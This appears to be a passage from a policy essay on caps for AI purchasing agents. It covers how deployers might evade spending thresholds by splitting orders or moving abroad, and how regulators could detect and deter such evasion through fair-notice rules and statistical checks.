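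Fair notice limits how severe the penalty under such a clause can be. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the US Supreme Court set aside the FCC's findings against broadcasters because the agency had not warned them that brief swearing or nudity could count as indecent. The anti-avoidance clause should therefore first require the limit to be recalculated, and allow a fine only if the deployer repeats the arrangement after a warning. The structuring seizures are a reason to be especially careful about treating a suspicious pattern as proof.

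Deployers can also appeal to a rule's purpose to excuse breaking its wording. Meers, Halliday and Tomlinson (2023), in *Creative Non-compliance*, studied people who followed the spirit of Britain's Covid lockdown rules but not the letter. A manager could similarly skip the approval for a $5,200 order of screws, reasoning that the order is harmless because the company can cancel it tomorrow. If every deployer could make that argument, the $5,000 threshold would lose the certainty that makes it enforceable. The clause above can extend a limit to an arrangement outside its wording, but it doesn't excuse anyone who breaks the wording.

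Advance answers have a drawback that McBarnet and Whelan would recognise. Each answer shows other deployers what the regulator will allow, and an advisory firm could collect hundreds. The regulator could make each answer binding only for the company that asked, and publish summaries so that small workshops learn as much as large ones.

### When an imperfect proxy is good enough

Even after these repairs, a determined deployer could get around some of the limits. That matters less when evasion costs more than compliance. Suppose a sawmill gives 5% off a single order of $18,000 and charges $150 for each delivery. Splitting the order in four to avoid a manager's review loses the $900 discount and adds $450 in delivery charges. It saves the manager five minutes, worth $2.50 at $30 an hour. A company would pay $1,350 to avoid the review only if it expected the manager to refuse the order, and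 those are the orders a regulator most wants to see.

What a company would give up also discourages it from moving. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* describes how the bundling of laws and resources, and a company's need for public acceptance, constrain arbitrage. A furniture maker, for example, can't move only its spending cap to another country. It would need a real affiliate there, with its own accounts, taxes and staff, and would still have to ship the oak home.

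Evasion can also leave evidence. Suppose 60 of a deployer's 2,000 orders a year, or 3%, normally fall between $4,500 and $5,000. Chance alone would rarely push that number below 45 or above 75. If the platform counted 200, an inspector would have good reason to visit, even if each order looked normal. There could be an innocent explanation, such as a supplier that sells oak in $4,800 loads. The count would not reveal a company that splits one order a year, but that company would also do little damage.

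A cap without these advantages is much weaker. A cap on quotes, for example, does little unless the platform also counts the prices in each reply. Technical progress is even harder to detect, because a deployer whose agent does more within the same limits isn't evading the rule and creates no suspicious pattern. California learned partly from information Anthropic chose to publish that its threshold had become outdated. A rule for purchasing agents could require platforms to report each year how many orders, quotes and hours of human work their agents complete within each limit, so that the regulator doesn't have to rely on a company's announcement.
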